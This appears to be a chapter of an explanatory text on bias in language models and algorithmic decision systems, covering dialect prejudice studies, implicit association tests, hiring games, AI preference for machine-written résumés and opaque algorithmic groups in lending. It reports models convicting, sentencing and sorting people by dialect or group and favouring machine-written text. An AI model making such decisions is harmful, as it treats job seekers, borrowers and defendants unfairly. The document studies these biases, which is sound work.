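Unlike GloVe, which only represents words, a language model can answer questions about people. Companies have discouraged offensive answers by asking raters to compare a model's answers and training the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. This works on faults that raters can see in an answer. If a model suggests a job as a cook to someone who writes in a particular dialect, the answer may look reasonable unless the rater also sees what the model suggests to other people.

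Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for African American English and standard American English in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and translated versions in standard English. One version might begin "I be so happy" and the other "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt that didn't mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and measured the probability of various adjectives as the next word. They also ran the test on unrelated tweets in each dialect, because people's choice of topic can also vary with dialect.

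The study covered 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For the three older models, the five adjectives most closely tied to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". The same three words were among white Americans' top five stereotypes of African Americans in surveys from 1933 and 1951. When the researchers asked the models directly about African Americans, the adjectives were much more favourable.

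Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which was trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, which was trained with it, to see what the feedback changes. They scored the models' top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt names African Americans | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Prompt contains only the dialect | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The improvement in the first row was statistically significant, but the change in the second was not. Larger models were better at processing African American English but showed more prejudice against its speakers. Hofmann and colleagues think that developers remove overt racism because they know to look for it, while common sets of human feedback contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally.

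The prejudice also affected the models' decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they chose a death sentence in 27.7% and 22.8% of cases, respectively. They also tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, though this association explained only about a fifth of the variation in job prestige.

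These percentages don't predict what would happen in a real trial, because no court decides a case from one tweet. The comparison between dialects is stronger evidence, because the translated tweets had the same meaning as the originals. Tests with Appalachian English and with deliberately garbled text indicated that the models were not simply penalising all dialects or all unusual spelling.

### Models that pass explicit tests

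In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for similar gaps in other stereotypes. They first gave GPT-4 three standard bias tests, which it largely passed. One test uses questions that can't be answered from the information given, such as which of two people didn't work hard enough. GPT-4 correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time.

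They then turned the word-association test into a prompt, which made it usable on commercial models whose internal numbers are secret. The prompt lists words in random order and asks the model to write one of two group words, such as "girl" or "boy", after each. The score is

share of "girl" words that are humanities + share of "boy" words that are sciences − 1.

The bias score runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no bias. In one example, GPT-4 assigned "girl" to five of seven humanities subjects and "boy" to five of seven sciences, so the score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", for a score of 1. Bai and colleagues note that people have this association too, but less uniformly.

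The researchers tested eight models with about 33,600 prompts and found bias in 19 of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The bias was strongest for race, and larger models tended to be more biased. In one result, the models instead favoured gay people. The models never refused the word task, though they refused about 20% of a related set of decisions. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to check its own answers, it missed most of the bias.

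In *Aligned but Blind* (2025), Sun, Mao and colleagues tested two versions of Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta. Both had learned from the same text, but only one had then been trained further. In the explicit prompts, the model had to say how far it agreed that, for instance, "black" is related to "revolver". In the implicit prompts, it had to match the words itself. The race results are complicated by the fact that "black" and "white" are also colours.

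| Share of biased answers | Before later training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit prompts (ideal: 0%) | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Implicit prompts (ideal: 50%) | 64.1% | 91.4% |

The trained model's figure was 93.6% with a prompt stating that the words were colours, almost the same as with no explanation. The figure fell to 38.5% when the prompt used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, meaning the model linked the negative words more often with the white names.

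Sun and colleagues conclude that the later training teaches a model to avoid bias when it detects race, but also makes it less likely to detect race when a word is ambiguous. In a supporting experiment on a smaller Llama model, they copied the internal numbers for "black" and "white" from a prompt that was clearly about race into the implicit prompts, and the share of biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. A less worrying explanation for part of the result is that the test picks up associations with colours, since many revolvers are black. Colour associations can't explain the findings about dialect, where neither word appeared, or the smaller biases that Bai and colleagues found against African and Arab names.

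Other tests point to the same gap between open and indirect statements. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that models showed no bias when asked directly but usually paired negative words with "transgender" and positive ones with "cisgender", whatever the prompt's language. In *Do LLMs Align Human Values Regarding Social Biases?*, Liu and Chu (2025) asked 12 models to judge whether answers were biased. The models missed more bias when the question was polite. For example, they did better with "Who was not comfortable using the phone?" than with a question about who was giving someone else the chance to learn to use it, though both questions invite a guess about age.

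Later training can still reduce some indirect biases. *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2024) tested 77 models by having them complete sentences that began with words such as "We are". Nearly all the models without later training favoured their "own" group and disparaged others, but only some of those with it did.

### Why hiring tests disagree

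Bai and colleagues also tested whether the associations affect decisions. They had GPT-4 write short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate and then recommend one as an executive and the other as a secretary. The model tended to recommend the white candidate as the executive. It also favoured white-sounding names over Hispanic, Asian and Arabic ones for higher-status jobs. In a similar test with a married couple, Julia and Ben, it usually suggested that Julia lead a workshop on weddings and Ben lead one on management.

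The pattern changed when the researchers asked about one person at a time. The table shows how often GPT-4 answered yes when asked whether someone should have a certain role, averaged over many kinds of decision.

| | Favourable role | Unfavourable role |
|---|---|---|
| Member of a marginalised group | 97% | 85% |
| Member of the other group | 93% | 59% |

An auditor could reach different conclusions about GPT-4 depending on the test. Asking only about favourable roles would show a slight preference for the marginalised group. Asking about unfavourable roles would show that the model was much more likely to assign them to that group. Making the model choose between two people would show a clear preference for the other group.

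Forcing a model to choose between two people can turn a tiny difference in their scores into a consistent preference. Suppose a model scores one candidate's suitability at 0.71 and the other's at 0.70. If the pass mark is 0.5, it approves both, but if it has to choose one, it can pick the same person every time. Bai and colleagues suggest that human feedback may also have strengthened biases in comparisons, because it consists of comparisons between answers.

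A model's bias can also depend on how a prompt conveys race. The Llama model that linked "black" with negative words did the opposite with names, perhaps because a name like DeShawn made race obvious enough to trigger behaviour learned in later training. GPT-4 showed no negative association with Asian or Hispanic names in the word test but still steered people with those names towards lower-status jobs. An audit that uses one kind of clue to race therefore can't establish which groups a model favours in general.

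Bai and colleagues' test was less realistic than Bertrand and Mullainathan's, which sent employers identical résumés. GPT-4 wrote the candidates' profiles itself, so a stereotype could enter through the profile as well as the recommendation. The jobs were also chosen to match the word-association test, and GPT-4 had to make one candidate an executive and the other a secretary, a choice few employers face. To compare the two tests, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 complete the word task and then make a decision in the same prompt. Each one-point rise in the word score was associated with about 2.7 times the odds of a discriminatory decision, but writing the stereotyped list may itself have influenced the decision.

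In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*, Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) used questions closer to those people ask chatbots. A program wrote versions of each question that differed only in the user's sex, race or religion, collected three answers to each version, and kept revising the questions that produced the most biased answers. In one example from the paper, a company's co-founder asks for an email proposing how to divide the shares among three founders. Grok 4, a model from xAI, proposed 40% for a male user and an equal split for a female user.

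GPT-5 had the lowest average bias of the models tested, but every model gave biased answers in some situations. Because the researchers selected questions that elicit bias, the results show where bias can occur, not how often users encounter it. Earlier research they cite found limited bias in average conversations. Bias could still be serious in a few areas, so an employer who uses a model only for hiring needs to know how biased it is in hiring.

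These disagreements make it hard to argue that models simply mirror society. GloVe did reflect the proportions of women in different jobs quite closely, but what people publish can differ from the world it depicts. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues found that the growth of images online makes gender bias significantly worse (*Online images amplify gender bias*, 2024). A model that copies such material perfectly can therefore reproduce a distortion in the media.

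In the dialect study, the models described speakers of African American English with adjectives more negative than any stereotype of African Americans that researchers had recorded in surveys. Some of this negativity may come from web text in which people write mock versions of the dialect to ridicule its speakers, and survey participants may also be less candid than anonymous writers. Later training can reverse a bias when the group is obvious but leave it in place when it isn't. Because a model's answer depends on all of this, a bias in its output is weak evidence of how strong the same bias is among people.

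### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave Bai and colleagues' word test to four families of models with and without such reasoning. They covered 15 stereotypes and repeated each test 50 times. The average scores, where zero means no bias, were:

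| Family | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning cut the score by more than two-thirds for GPT and Claude and made no significant difference for Gemini or Llama. The Claude reduction is more convincing because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model, while for GPT they had to compare two models that may differ in other ways. Llama had no built-in reasoning, so they told it to think step by step.

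The reduction was greatest for the link between race and guilt, and almost zero for skin tone and body weight. Apsel and Jones point out that words like "dark", "light", "fat" and "thin" have many uses unrelated to people. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that a model is less biased when a prompt is clearly about race.

Apsel and Jones repeated the test with words that have harmless associations. "Cause", for example, is a neutral word that usually appears near bad things, such as damage and illness, while "restore" usually appears near good ones. Reasoning did not reduce these associations in any of the four families, which suggests that it does not weaken all learned associations. Apsel and Jones think reasoning may instead help some models apply the values that developers taught them about social groups. That would also explain why the results vary between companies, since their later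 training differs.

A lower score on this test may not mean fairer decisions, which Apsel and Jones did not test. A model that reasons may be more likely to produce an acceptable list of words while the same associations still affect its choices elsewhere. Apsel and Jones also cite research in which reasoning made bias worse on some explicit tests. To find out whether reasoning makes a model's hiring recommendations fairer, an employer would have to compare them with reasoning on and off. The models Apsel and Jones tested, like the leading ones in Staab and colleagues' comparison, came out in 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for models released in 2026.

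## Biases that systems form from their own experience

Language models learn people's stereotypes from text, but a system can also form a bias about a group that its training data never mentioned. This can happen when it makes a series of decisions and uses the results to guide later ones. One chance result early on can then determine how it treats the whole group, much as a few extra crime records can keep patrols returning to the same district. A language model can form such a bias without retraining, by adapting to earlier decisions that appear in its prompt.

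### How one failure becomes a reputation

Anyone who makes the same kind of choice repeatedly faces a trade-off between exploration (trying an option to learn about it) and exploitation (repeating what has worked). Suppose an employer has found that 90% of its hires from group A succeed, but knows nothing about group B and treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. B's expected rate is then 50%, so hiring one person from B instead of A loses 0.4 of a success on average. B has a 10% chance of having a rate above 90%, and if it does, it is better than A by 5 percentage points on average. Even if a single hire revealed B's exact rate, the employer would gain an average of only 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 of a success on each later hire, so it would need 80 more hires to make up the loss. If it has only 40 jobs to fill, it can expect more successes by hiring only from A.

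The arithmetic is correct if A's record provides no information about B. An employer who expected the groups to be alike would predict a 90% success rate for both and could hire from B without lowering the expected success rate.

The table shows how a false impression can start. The employer hires from the same group again after a success and tries another group after a failure. Every applicant has a 90% chance of succeeding, regardless of group.

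| Round | Job | Group hired | Result | Next time a similar job comes up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doctor | Aima | Failure | Try another group |
| 2 | Janitor | Weki | Success | Hire a Weki |
| 3 | Teacher | Tufa | Success | Hire a Tufa |
| 4 | Cashier | Weki | Success | Hire a Weki |
| 5 | Professor | Tufa | Success | Hire a Tufa |

The Aima doctor was one of the unlucky 10%. The employer may never hire another Aima for a professional job, which would leave this one failure as the group's whole record. The Tufas keep doing well, which seems to confirm the choice. If ten similar jobs come up, the chance that the first group hired gets all ten is 0.9⁹, or 39%. The employer has no reason to notice a problem, because its hires succeed as often as they would if it hired evenly from both groups.

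In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2021) proposed that human stereotypes can originate in choices that make sense one at a time. These choices can leave a person with a false picture of several groups, even if the person started with no prejudice and the groups don't differ.

### The hiring game

Bai and other psychologists later turned the idea into a game, which Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave to language models in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*. The player acts as a hiring consultant filling 40 vacancies in a fictional city. For each vacancy, the player chooses among four applicants, one from each of four invented groups (Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki), and knows nothing else about them. The player then learns whether the person hired was a good fit, and earns a point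 if so. Every applicant has a 90% chance of being a good fit for every job, but the player doesn't know this.

The jobs fall into four types by how competent and how warm people expect the workers to be. Doctors are rated high on both and janitors low on both, while lawyers are seen as competent but cold, and childcare aides as warm but less competent. The design removes several common causes of prejudice, because the player belongs to none of the groups, the instructions are simple, and each group has the same number of applicants.

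Wu and colleagues measured how far each player sorted the groups into different types of job. For each group, they calculated the entropy of its jobs,

H = −Σ (share of the group's hires in a job type) × log₂(that share),

which is 2 bits if the hires are spread evenly over the four types, 1 bit if they are split evenly between two types, and 0 if they are all in one. The stratification index is

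2 − average H across the four groups,

averaged over all the games. Its maximum is 2 bits, when every group works in only one type of job. The index ignores how many jobs each group gets, so it measures sorting and not exclusion.

| Player | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random hiring | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, with written reasoning | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models | 1.39 |
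| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without written reasoning | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random hiring scores above zero because each group gets only about ten jobs, which are rarely spread evenly across the four types. If each group has one main type of job and the rest of its hires are spread evenly over the other three, an index of 0.84 means that about three-quarters of its hires are in the main type, 1.39 means 90%, and 1.83 means 98%.

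The human figure comes from 200 American online workers. After playing, they also rated some groups as more competent or more caring than others, so they had formed opinions about the groups as well as habits.

### Did the models bring the bias with them?

Wu and colleagues played 30 games with each model and prompt, and found that a group that supplied the doctors in one game could supply the janitors in the next. This suggests that the bias didn't simply come from the groups' names. If the models associated "Tufa" with doctors more than "Weki", the Tufas should have got the professional jobs in every game. The researchers measured how much each group's mix of jobs varied between games, where 0 means the mix never changed and higher values mean it varied more. The average was 0.52 for the models and 0.47 for people.

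A 2026 revision of the paper applies the same measure to inherited bias. When the groups were White, Black, Hispanic and Asian and the jobs were ones people associate with those groups, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the applicants about as strongly as before, but the variation fell to between 0.14 and 0.30. The models gave the same groups the same jobs each time, as one would expect if the pattern came from their training.

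The models also filled single vacancies with no earlier hires to learn from. Over 400 such choices, they scored between 0.03 and 0.23 on the index. Wu and colleagues regard these scores as safely below the 0.25 for random hiring, but that comparison is too generous. Chance imbalances shrink as the number of hires grows, so random hiring over 400 choices would score only about 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 without written reasoning scored 0.23 and also had the lowest variation between games, at 0.30, so some of its very high score in the games may come from associations with the invented names. The evidence for newly formed bias is much stronger for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scored 0.04 on single vacancies and 0.60 for variation between games.

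Newer and larger models sorted the groups more than their predecessors in all six model families tested. They also did better on BBQ, a standard bias test made up of separate questions, so a developer who relied on that test would see steady improvement. Wu and colleagues suggest that better models draw firmer conclusions from past results. The older models' low scores on the index don't necessarily mean that they were fairer in any useful sense. Claude 3 Haiku's index was less than an eighth of Claude Sonnet 4's, but it was also about the level of random hiring, which is what a model that ignored past results would score.

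### What reduced the sorting

Wu and colleagues tried several changes to the models' settings, the game and the instructions.

| Change | Effect on the index |
|---|---|
| Write out reasoning before choosing | Usually lower, but often not by a significant amount |
| Make the model's output more random | No significant change in three models, and a small fall in a fourth |
| Cut every success rate from 90% to 10% | Lower, especially with written reasoning |
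| Ask for fairness, or describe fairness or diversity as a value | Sometimes lower |
| Pay a bonus for variety | Below random hiring for almost every model, though Gemini stayed biased |

Low success rates force exploration because a player who keeps failing has to try something else. With written reasoning, Llama 4 Maverick's index was only 0.31 when applicants succeeded 10% of the time. But few real jobs have success rates that low. When the researchers used GPT-4o's estimates of the share of people who could do each job, from 6% to 87%, GPT-4o's index was 0.60 with written reasoning and 0.82 without.

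The bonus for variety was 1/(1 + n) points, where n was the number of people from the same group the player had already hired for that type of job. The first Aima professional earned an extra point and the sixth earned a sixth of a point. Since a successful hire was worth only one point, spreading the jobs evenly became the best way to score. The result therefore shows that models follow a clear incentive, which is useful to an employer, but it doesn't show that they stopped generalising about groups. When the groups really did differ, in a version where each was best at one type of job, the bonus reduced the number of successful hires.

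More information about the applicants also helped. In a similar game about settling refugees in Canadian cities, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by an average of 0.70, while adding hair colour and the shape of a tattoo lowered it by 0.42. However, the index measured only sorting by ethnic group. A model that stopped treating a failure as evidence about the Ket, one of the peoples in the game, might have started treating it as evidence about people over 50. The index would then fall even though the bias had moved to a different group.

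The 2026 revision also tested whether the models could find real differences. Each group had a 90% success rate in one type of job and rates of 85%, 80% and 75% in the others. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini named the best group for a job only 26.3% of the time, barely better than guessing, and 80 rounds made no significant difference. The task was nearly impossible, though Wu and colleagues blame poor exploration. With four groups and four types of job, even hiring spread equally across every combination gives 2.5 results for each in 40 rounds and five in 80, far too few to tell 90% from 85%. The models' low score is less worrying than how firmly they had sorted people on so little evidence.

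### Picking up a bias from other people or other agents

A model can also go wrong by inferring a preference from choices that don't show one. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. In one experiment, they wrote in the prompt that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, 28 to 26, and so on. Anyone would choose the larger amount, so these choices don't show which currency people like. The models still favoured the currency that people had chosen. A hiring model might similarly mistake a record of managers choosing qualified Tufas over unqualified Wekis for a preference for Tufas, though nobody tested this with groups of people.

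When several models work together, they can develop a shared bias that none of them shows alone. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, found this in groups of language-model agents with no central coordinator. The agents played a version of the "naming game", according to Neuroscience News' *AI’s Spontaneously Develop Social Norms Like Humans*. In the usual form of this game, players meet in pairs, each proposes a name for something, and they succeed if the names match. The whole population came to use one name. The group could develop a strong preference for certain names even when individual agents had none, and a small committed minority could make everyone switch.

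A simple model shows how this is possible. Suppose 20 agents choose between names X and Y, and a new agent picks either with equal probability. Ten start with each name. Whenever two agents disagree, one of them switches, and 55% of the time it is the one using Y. The number of agents using X then moves up or down by one at each disagreement until everyone agrees. The chance that X wins is

1 ÷ (1 + (0.45/0.55)¹⁰) = 88%.

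With 100 agents, X wins almost every time. An auditor who tested one new agent would see an even split, because the small bias toward X appears only in how agents respond to each other.

Ashery and colleagues' agents were agreeing on names, and a preference for one name over another is harmless. Their result shows that testing agents separately can miss a group's bias. The naming game can't show whether agents that discuss job applicants would converge on a prejudice in the same way.

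### A preference for machine-written text

Some language models favour text written by a model over text written by a person. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had models choose between a human-written and a model-written description of each of 109 products, 100 academic papers and 250 films. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time. Human judges chose them only 36% of the time, so the models weren't simply choosing what people would consider better writing.

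It matters whether each model favours its own writing or all models favour machine writing in general. If each favoured its own, a job applicant would have to guess which model the employer uses. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the 2025 data to find out. For products, a model chose its own text over the human version 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time. Across all three kinds of item, the adjusted advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.8 to 4.6. The analysis would probably have detected an advantage of 5 points, but not one of 2 or 3. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the answer affects its business.

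Familiarity may explain the shared preference. Żatuchin cites research by Wataoka and colleagues in which models gave higher scores to text they could easily predict, whoever wrote it. Text from any language model tends to consist of likely words, so it would score higher even if the judge didn't know its source.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested models' preference for their own writing on 2,245 real résumés written before language models were common. Models wrote new versions of each opening summary, using the rest of the résumé for the facts. Each model then chose the stronger of the human summary and its own. After adjusting for length, tone and other signs of quality, the five larger models had a bias of 67% to 82%. These figures are differences between two probabilities, so GPT-4o's 82% means that it chose its own version 91% of the time and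 the human one 9%. The preference usually weakened but mostly persisted when the model had only polished the person's summary.

Xu and colleagues call this "self-preference", but a general preference for machine-written text would produce the same result when the only alternative is written by a human. Their comparisons between models fit a general preference better. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over those of two other models, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. When the researchers used human judgments of quality instead of statistical adjustments, none of the three models they compared showed a significant preference for its own text over another model's.

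To estimate how a preference for machine-written text could affect hiring, researchers gave a model ten résumés, a human-written and a machine-written version for each of five people, and had it pick four for interview. Across 24 occupations, the machine-written versions were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. Real applicants also differ in experience, so style should matter less in practice. Forcing the model to choose may also exaggerate the preference, as it could have when GPT-4 had to pick an executive and a secretary.

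Xu and colleagues tried telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé, which lowered the bias from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3 but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o. They also tried adding two small models and taking a majority vote, which lowered GPT-4o's bias to 30%. Much of that drop could come from noise. If the two small models chose at random, they would outvote GPT-4o a quarter of the time and halve its bias to 41%. An employer would need to check that such a panel still picks good candidates.

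### Who writes without AI?

People who write their own résumés are at a disadvantage here, though no discrimination law lists them as a group and they may have nothing else in common. Unlike age, this is something they can change, by using a chatbot. But an applicant who doesn't know how the employer screens résumés has no reason to use one.

It isn't known how much this group overlaps with older or poorer people. Xu and colleagues warn that the bias could widen existing inequalities if access to language models differs between socioeconomic or linguistic groups, but they didn't measure who uses the models.

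| | Younger applicants | Older applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Use a model for their résumé | 80% | 50% |
| Users who make the shortlist | 40% | 40% |
| Non-users who make the shortlist | 25% | 25% |
| **All who make the shortlist** | **37%** | **32.5%** |

The penalty for writing without AI is 15 percentage points, but the gap between the age groups is only 4.5 points. If older applicants used AI as often as younger ones, a comparison by age would show no gap, but non-users of every age would still face the same penalty. The same calculation applies to income. An employer could find the real numbers by asking applicants how they wrote their résumés, though some might not answer honestly.

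### From short games to working agents

A model that reads each résumé in a new session, with no record of earlier hires, can't form the kind of bias seen in the hiring game. It would need a memory of how past hires turned out and some way to link those results to a group. The 2026 revision includes a test in which GPT-4o and Gemini used ReAct, a common method for building agents that alternate between reasoning and using tools. They still sorted the groups strongly, with indexes of 1.11 and 1.42. The result is therefore less likely to depend on a chat format, but the test didn't involve a memory that lasts for months.

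Working agents would also get slower and messier feedback. In the game, the result arrives immediately and shows only whether one person suited one job. An employer may wait a year to learn whether a hire was good, and never learns how the people it rejected would have done. With fewer results, an agent has less to generalise from, but each result may also carry more weight. Real résumés contain much more information than a group name, and extra information reduced sorting by ethnic group in the refugee game. But résumés also contain many more features that an agent could use to form new groups, such as a university, a previous employer or a hobby.

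A test before deployment can't detect a bias that forms afterwards, so an employer would have to examine the agent's decisions over time. Two employers who started with the same model might find biases against different people. The preference for machine-written text doesn't depend on memory, so a test before deployment can detect it, and it could affect ordinary résumé screening from the first day.

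The models in these experiments came out in 2025 or earlier. The trend within each family was towards more sorting, but the leading models of late 2026 may play differently, particularly if their developers have since trained them to explore. The preference for machine-written text may also have changed as models' writing styles have.

Human review may not catch either bias. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people chose candidates for 16 jobs with recommendations from a simulated language model. The candidates were equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. When the recommendations were severely biased by race, people followed them about 90% of the time. Most people know that hiring can be racially biased, but few reviewers would think to check whether the rejected applicants had written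 their own résumés.

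## How algorithms sort people into groups without names

Few people think of those who write their own résumés as a group, but anyone can understand what they share. A model can also mark people down for a combination of facts that makes no obvious sense to anyone, including the organisation that uses the model.

### Groups people understand and groups they don't

Wachter (2022), in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability*, sorts the groups that a model can act on into three types:

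- Protected groups and their proxies, such as women, or graduates of a women's college where the college stands in for sex.
- Unprotected groups that people understand, such as dog owners, video gamers, single parents and the poor.
- Incomprehensible groups, whose features or boundaries people cannot meaningfully understand.

Wachter calls both unprotected and incomprehensible groups "algorithmic groups". Organisations based decisions on unprotected groups long before machine learning. In *Will Lending Decisions Be Based on Consumer Use of Capital Letters?*, Sovern recalls a 1982 article about a credit score that used the first letter of the applicant's surname. Machine learning makes such patterns easier to find. If a model linked video games to low earnings, for example, gamers might lose out on loans or never see certain job adverts.

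Some groups are incomprehensible to people because of the features that define them. Wachter's examples of such features include single pixels, mouse movements and web traffic. ZestFinance, an American credit-scoring company, combined facts about each applicant into "metavariables", some of which could be written only as equations, according to the Community Development Bankers Association's *ZestFinance Uses Big Data to Rate Credit*.

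Other groups are based on ordinary features, but the rule for who belongs is unintelligible. Wachter describes a program that clusters social media users by how often they use each word. Anyone can understand a word count, but the rule that puts two friends in different clusters may combine thousands of these counts.

A rule can also be easy to read without describing any familiar kind of person. Mann and Matzner (2020), in *Challenging Algorithmic Profiling*, imagine a system that disadvantages people with a particular browsing history, make of computer and taste in bands. They call this "emergent discrimination". Someone could write the rule in one sentence, but by Wachter's standard the boundary could still be incomprehensible, because people don't use such rules to tell each other apart.

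Wachter argues that algorithmic groups can rarely be linked to protected groups in practice. This may not hold for groups built from everyday behaviour, because several weak clues combined can reveal much about someone's race or sex. An auditor would have to check each group to find out whether it is linked to a protected one.

### Refused at one in the morning

A decision tree is a model that sorts borrowers into groups using a series of yes-or-no questions. To build one, the software tries every available question on the past loans and keeps the one that most reduces the average squared error. It then repeats the search within each of the two resulting groups, and stops when another question would reduce the error too little or leave too few loans to learn from. Everyone in the same final group, called a leaf, gets the same score, which is the share of past borrowers in that leaf who defaulted.

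Suppose an online lender has 10,000 past loans and also recorded how each borrower filled in the form. One path through its tree looks like this:

| Borrowers | Loans | Defaults | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Applied between midnight and 5 a.m. | 2,000 | 270 | 13.5% |
| Also used the browser that came with the device | 800 | 150 | 18.8% |
| Also typed their name without capitals | 200 | 60 | 30% |

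As before, the lender earns $500 on a repaid loan and loses $2,000 on a default, so it refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 20%. Only the leaf for people who give all three answers is above that, so the lender refuses them and approves everyone else, including most of those who apply at night.

The score can be accurate. If 30% of such borrowers also default on the loans held back from training, lending to another 200 of them would bring in $70,000 from the 140 who repay and lose $120,000 on the 60 who don't. Refusing all 200 saves the lender $50,000 but denies loans to the 140 who would have repaid.

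The group can also be unrelated to any protected attribute in the data. Suppose half of the 200 are women, and the group has the same mix of sexes, ages and races as borrowers generally. Thirty of the 100 women and 30 of the 100 men defaulted. The test for hidden proxies would find a real pattern that doesn't correspond to any recorded protected attribute, but it would miss a link to anything the lender never recorded.

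A lender whose model is one small decision tree could read the rule that sorts people into groups. But many lenders' models add up the scores of hundreds of trees, so the combination of traits that defines a group may not appear in any single tree. Reports by sex, age and race would look normal, and so would the profits. Wachter notes that organisations have little incentive to find out who belongs to such groups, because the model works without that information.

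With 100 yes-or-no features, three answers can define about 1.3 million different groups, and some will look risky by luck. In a set of 20 loans with a true default rate of 10%, six or more will default about 1.1% of the time, so a search through 1,000 such sets would turn up about 11 false alarms. Testing on held-back loans would expose most of them. Luck is unlikely to explain the leaf of 200 borrowers, because 60 of them defaulted and the overall rate would predict 20.

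### Clusters and networks

Clustering software groups people with similar records rather than predicting an outcome. The organisation using it then decides how to treat each group. A common method, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres and assigns each person to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats both steps until nobody changes group.

Suppose a shop's five customers visit its website late at night 1, 2, 7, 10 and 11 times a month. With two centres, the software puts the first two customers in one group and the other three in another. The centres are 1.5 and 9.3, so the boundary lies halfway between them, at about 5.4 visits. The shop can read this boundary as a number because there is only one feature, but if the software used 5,000 word counts instead, the boundary would depend on a weighted sum of all 5,000, which nobody can picture.

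A neural network gives similar scores to people it represents with similar internal numbers, even if their files look little alike to a human reader. In one common design, each unit in the network is either on or off for a given person. Everyone with the same on-off pattern falls into one region, and the network scores them all with a single formula. The region is like a leaf of a decision tree, but each of its borders can depend on every feature at once.

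### Why the groups don't last

Retraining can change all of these boundaries. In the lender's tree, the question about the time of day lowers the average squared error only from 0.0900 to 0.0897. Another question, such as whether the applicant arrived through an advert, might do almost as well. A few months of new loans could move that question to the top of the tree, and every later question would then divide a different set of people. The leaf of 200 might disappear and its members end up in several other leaves.

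A person's group can change because of what other people do. If two customers who visit 30 times a month join the shop, they form a group of their own and the boundary moves to about 18 visits. The customers with 7, 10 and 11 visits now share a group with those who visit once or twice, though their habits haven't changed.

People also move in and out of these groups while the model stays the same. An applicant whom the lender refuses at one in the morning could get the loan by applying after lunch. Wachter gives the example of someone who loses a job today because of their browser and might lose one tomorrow because of their shopping habits (Wachter and Sutcliffe, 2022, *How can we protect members of algorithmic groups from AI-generated unfair outcomes?*). This movement makes it hard to show that any one group has suffered over time. To investigate a refusal, an auditor needs the version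 of the model that made it and the applicant's data from that moment.

The refused applicant is unlikely to suspect any of this. A woman who suspects sex discrimination can compare her treatment with men's, but people who typed their names in lower case at night have no way to find each other. Even someone who knew that the lender recorded typing wouldn't know which style it preferred, or that typing mattered only after midnight. Wachter calls such traits "artificially immutable" because in practice people can't control them.

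Lenders seldom publish successive versions of their models, so it is uncertain how quickly real groups change. A strong pattern, such as a link between missed payments and later default, should survive retraining. Small groups defined by several weak features are the most likely to appear or disappear between versions.

### Where the best-known examples come from

Wachter lists several real cases, including Dutch insurers that charge more for certain house numbers. *Discrimination and AI in insurance* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, van Bekkum and colleagues, 2025) traces this case to a 2015 study by the Consumentenbond, the Dutch consumers' association, which compared 31 insurers in the province of Utrecht. Three of them priced by the letter after a house number, according to DutchNews.nl's *If you live at 83A, your insurance might be more expensive* (2015). In The Hague, a man at number 83A paid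 €105 more for car insurance than his neighbour at number 83.

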